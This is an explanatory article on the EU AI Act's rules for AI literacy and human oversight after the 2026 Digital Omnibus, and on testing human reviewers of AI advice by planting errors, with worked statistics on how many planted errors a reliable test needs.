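Three articles of the EU's AI Act cover what people need to know to work with AI or oversee it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, weakened one of these articles and postponed the other two. The table shows the position since the change took effect on 27 July 2026.

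| Article | Who must act | What they must do | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Organizations that supply or use any AI system | Take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025; new wording since 27 July 2026 |
| 14 | Suppliers of high-risk systems | Make the system one that people can understand, overrule and stop | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Organizations that use high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

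The December 2027 date applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as grading students or screening job applicants. Systems that are high-risk because they belong to products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, have until August 2028. A system already in use by its deadline is exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission must also specify by August 2027 which products can skip some requirements, possibly including Article 14, because their own safety rules protect people at least as well.

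Until December 2027, then, Article 4 is the only one of the three that binds anybody.

### Literacy, awareness and competence

Article 4 used to require organizations to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. Now they must only support the development of AI literacy, taking into account what their staff already know and where they will use the system. Under the new text, nobody has to guarantee a specific level of literacy in any individual. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an "obligation of means", which requires an effort but not a result. The European Parliament and Council explain that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organization and especially burdened small ones.

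The loss may matter less for the safety of AI advice than it seems, because AI literacy is mostly background in AI, which studies have not reliably linked to catching errors.

Articles 14 and 26 deal more directly with the reviewer's job. The Omnibus did not change their wording, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Under Article 14, a supplier must deliver a high-risk system in a form that enables overseers to understand its capacities and limitations, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, overrule it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. These abilities cover all four steps of a review. But the supplier only has to make them possible, and Article 26 addresses whether a particular overseer has them.

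Article 26 requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It does not specify how much competence is necessary or how to establish it. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, Article 14 also requires at least two such people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

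The Act is much more exact about the AI system than about the person who reviews its advice. Article 9 requires suppliers to test a high-risk system against metrics and thresholds they defined in advance, and Article 15 requires them to declare its accuracy. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a threshold for the reviewer. Article 13 could help reviewers more than either, because it requires suppliers to describe the known circumstances that affect a system's accuracy. An organization could turn that description into a targeted warning, provided it reaches the people who review the advice.

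The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* includes a similar commitment for military AI. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. Under provision G, states should train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand what the systems can and cannot do, make judgments that fit the context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". This goes further than Article 14 because the training is supposed to reduce the bias as well as make people aware of it. However, the declaration only sets out what states should do, and provision G includes no way to check whether the training has worked.

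Both texts mention automation bias but not the opposite error, rejecting correct advice, which can be just as deadly. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favor of their own wrong judgment. Training that only made the crew warier of machines would not have helped.

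### What a course certificate leaves open

A record of course attendance does not show that a reviewer catches errors, and neither does her sincere statement that she knows about automation bias. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken an AI course, and the engineering students in the life-support simulation had passed a test on checking diagnoses, but wrong advice still misled people in both groups.

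Skill is not enough either. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* summarizes Sterz and colleagues' argument that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions. She must have the power to intervene and know enough to recognize a risk. She must also be in control of her own conduct, which she may not be when exhausted, and want to do the job properly. Article 26 names authority, competence, training and "support", and fatigue and motivation could at best come under the last of these.

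Reviewers also need enough time. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers in their own fields. They often tried to check every answer, which left less than 15 seconds for each, and found this ineffective and frustrating. An employer could train such reviewers extensively and still get little oversight from them on that schedule.

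### The case against relying on reviewers

Some critics doubt that better rules for overseers would solve the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies also do harm. The promise of a human check, in his view, makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm, and front-line staff then take the blame for its mistakes. Green would require agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to justify using one at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to public review.

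In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticize the Act's reliance on awareness. They argue that requiring suppliers to enable awareness does not adequately address a system's design or the conditions of its use, and over-reliance depends on both. The requirement is also hard to enforce, because an inspector can read a training manual but can't easily tell whether a radiologist was aware of automation bias at a given moment. They want technical standards under the Act to draw on current research into automation bias, and both suppliers and users to be accountable.

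Gaube and colleagues, who include Laux, share much of this concern. They warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. But they think oversight can work, and propose judging it by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding goals for the person overseeing a system. The first is to take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. The second is to detect its errors. The third is to detect its errors and also trust it when it is right, so that person and system together may do better than either alone.

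An organization that states which of these it expects from its reviewers can test whether they achieve it. This would answer part of Green's objection, since he also wants evidence that oversight works before anyone depends on it. Deciding what to do when reviewers fail is harder. The test is useful if the organization then restricts the system or stops counting human review as a safeguard, but if it repeats the test until everyone passes, the certificate becomes another way to make a flawed system look safe.

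There is no direct evidence yet that organizations that test their reviewers prevent more harm. The experiments on planted errors show only that such tests are possible and that reviewers differ a lot. Still, the Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and it could use those guidelines to specify what counts as evidence of competence.

### Three months of ordinary oversight

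An employer might hope to avoid testing reviewers by letting them learn on the job. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw a chatbot that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. The tutors all knew statistics well enough to teach it. Each week they read anonymized chats and wrote feedback on the chatbot's behavior in at least five of them.

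Between weeks 5 and 9, only one tutor's questionnaire answers showed a growing sense of mastery of the task, and some tutors' sense of mastery fell. The tutors did not know whether their feedback changed anything. For the first two months it did not, because the lecturer wanted to establish its quality before letting it affect students.

They also lacked a common standard for a good answer. One tutor noticed that what looked like a problem in one chat looked like the opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can fix this, because somebody in charge has to decide how the chatbot should behave.

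In week 9, the researchers made six changes at once. These included giving tutors comments on their feedback, letting them share chats with each other, and revising the chatbot's instructions based on the feedback collected so far. Seven of the eight tutors then rated their own mastery higher than before, and the other rated it the same. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell which change helped, if any did. The tutors still doubted that their work had much effect.

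All of this concerns how competent the tutors felt. Faas and colleagues did not measure how many of the chatbot's errors the tutors caught, so the tutors may have improved without noticing. But the conditions for learning were poor, because the tutors rarely heard whether their judgments were right. Planting errors in the advice can make that feedback possible, because whoever planted them knows which advice is wrong.

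### A readiness test, step by step

A readiness test applies the methods of the experiments on AI advice to one reviewer and the tool she will actually use. For a clerk who reviews an AI tool's readings of invoices, it could run like this:

1. The tester decides what counts as an error and how serious each kind is. This is easy for an invoice total. For a tutoring chatbot, the people responsible for the course would have to agree on it first.
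2. The reviewer works with the real tool, on the usual screen and with the usual time per case. The cases come from past work and have confirmed answers.
3. The tester plants errors of known kinds, at about the rate at which the tool makes them. Mistakes that the tool has really made are best, since invented ones may be easier or harder to spot. The mix matters a great deal, because a tester could produce a flattering score just by planting large errors, which the experts in *EduPanel* found easier to catch.
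4. The tester includes right advice that looks doubtful, such as a correct total ten times higher than the supplier's usual one. Otherwise, a reviewer could pass by rejecting everything odd.
5. The tester records separately how much right advice and how much wrong advice the reviewer accepts, which together give her d'. The reviewer also marks where each mistake is, so that a lucky rejection doesn't count as a catch.
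6. The reviewer does a random selection of similar cases without the AI's advice.
7. The tester repeats all this after each model update, because what the reviewer knows about the old version's mistakes may no longer apply.

The unaided cases help explain a bad score. Suppose the clerk lets through half of the planted errors on handwritten invoices. If she also misreads half of such invoices when working alone, she lacks the skill to check them. If she reads 95% of them correctly alone, the AI's advice is causing her to miss errors.

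Unaided work also reveals a problem that Faas and colleagues raise, which is that an overseer who learns her standards from a system becomes less able to judge it independently. Several of their tutors valued the oversight task because they learned from it, including from how the chatbot answered.

| Result | Likely problem | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Makes similar mistakes with and without the AI | Too little task knowledge | Training in the task, or a different reviewer |
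| Right alone but follows wrong advice, without opening the source | Does not check | Practice with failures; a quicker way to check |
| Right alone but follows wrong advice, after opening the source | Checks without finding the mistake | Practice in comparing the advice with the source |
| Marks the mistake but keeps the AI's answer | Lacks authority or confidence | Clear permission to overrule the AI |
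| Catches errors but rejects a lot of right advice | Acceptance threshold too high | Feedback on the good advice she rejected |

A course on how AI works would not obviously improve any of these results. It might help a reviewer who skips checking because she thinks the tool is infallible, but few people seem to believe that after using one for a while.

### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors. Her detection rate is 80%, but luck plays a large part in so short a test, and on another day she might have caught 14 or 18. A 95% interval gives the range of true detection rates that are reasonably compatible with her result. One standard formula for it, the Wilson interval, is

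(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share of errors she caught, n is the number planted, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 16 of 20, this comes to (0.896 ± 0.200) ÷ 1.192, or about 58% to 92%. She may be missing two errors in five or only one in twelve.

Even for a reviewer who catches all 20 errors, the interval starts at 84%, so a test with 20 errors can't show that anyone catches at least 90%. A longer test narrows the interval, but at a realistic error rate the reviewer soon has to check a very large number of cases. The last two columns of the table assume that the tool is wrong 2% of the time and that each case takes two minutes.

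| Errors planted | Errors caught | 95% interval | Cases needed | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% | 1,000 | 33 |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% | 5,000 | 167 |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% | 20,000 | 667 |

A tester who cares only about a minimum standard could use a simpler rule and pass only reviewers who catch 29 errors out of 29. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors in the long run would pass less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ is about 0.047). A 95% standard would require 59 catches without a miss, and a 99% standard 299. But many good reviewers would fail, since someone who catches 95% of errors in the long run would pass the 29-error test only 23% of the time.

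These calculations also treat all errors as equally difficult. Suppose the 20 errors were of four kinds, five of each, and the clerk caught all of them except four of the five misread foreign currencies. Her overall score would still be 80%, despite her poor result on one kind of error. The interval for her catch rate on that kind runs from 4% to 62%, which is too wide to support certification, but her result is reason enough to give her practice with foreign currencies.

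Planting more errors would shorten the test, but the clerk's score would probably overstate how many errors she catches in ordinary work. If the tool were wrong 40% of the time, she would meet 20 errors in 50 cases and finish in under two hours. Meeting an error every few minutes would also give her more reason to stay alert than she has in ordinary work.

### Planting errors in everyday work

Airport security has the same problem, because weapons in real luggage are extremely rare. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software occasionally inserts the X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener decides whether to stop the bag, and the software then reveals that the threat was fake. Managers get a record of each screener's detection rate during normal shifts, and screeners get regular practice with feedback, which the tutors lacked.

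Laboratory research supports the worry about rare targets. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that volunteers searching images for target objects missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In follow-up experiments (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that rarity made people require more evidence before they reported a target, but did not make them worse at telling targets from other objects. Short bursts of retraining with frequent targets and full feedback led people to require less evidence when targets became rare again.

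These volunteers searched without any advice, so the numbers do not apply to someone reviewing an AI tool. If the general pattern does, a short test with many errors can give a fair idea of how well a reviewer tells errors from correct advice, but it will overstate the share of errors she catches at work. An organization could use such a test before she starts, mainly to find out whether she can recognize the tool's mistakes. It could then plant occasional errors in her daily work to find out whether she still recognizes them when they are rare.

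The second part takes a long time. If a reviewer handles 50 cases a day and one in 100 contains a planted error, she will see 20 errors in about two months (40 working days). Seeing 100 would take most of a year, by which time the supplier may have replaced the model. Ten reviewers together would see 200 in two months, and if they caught 160, the interval for the team's catch rate would be about 74% to 85%. The interval would be wider if they all saw the same errors, since several of them could miss the same very difficult case. A team result could support a claim about a department's oversight, but it would not be enough to certify any individual reviewer.

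If testers plant errors in live work, the software has to reveal and undo each one as soon as the reviewer has decided, or an invented overdose could reach a real patient. Planting errors also changes the work being tested. If a tool is wrong in 0.5% of cases and the tester adds errors to another 1%, the reviewer meets three times as many errors as before and knows that some of them are tests. This may well keep her more alert, but then her measured detection rate holds only while the planting continues.
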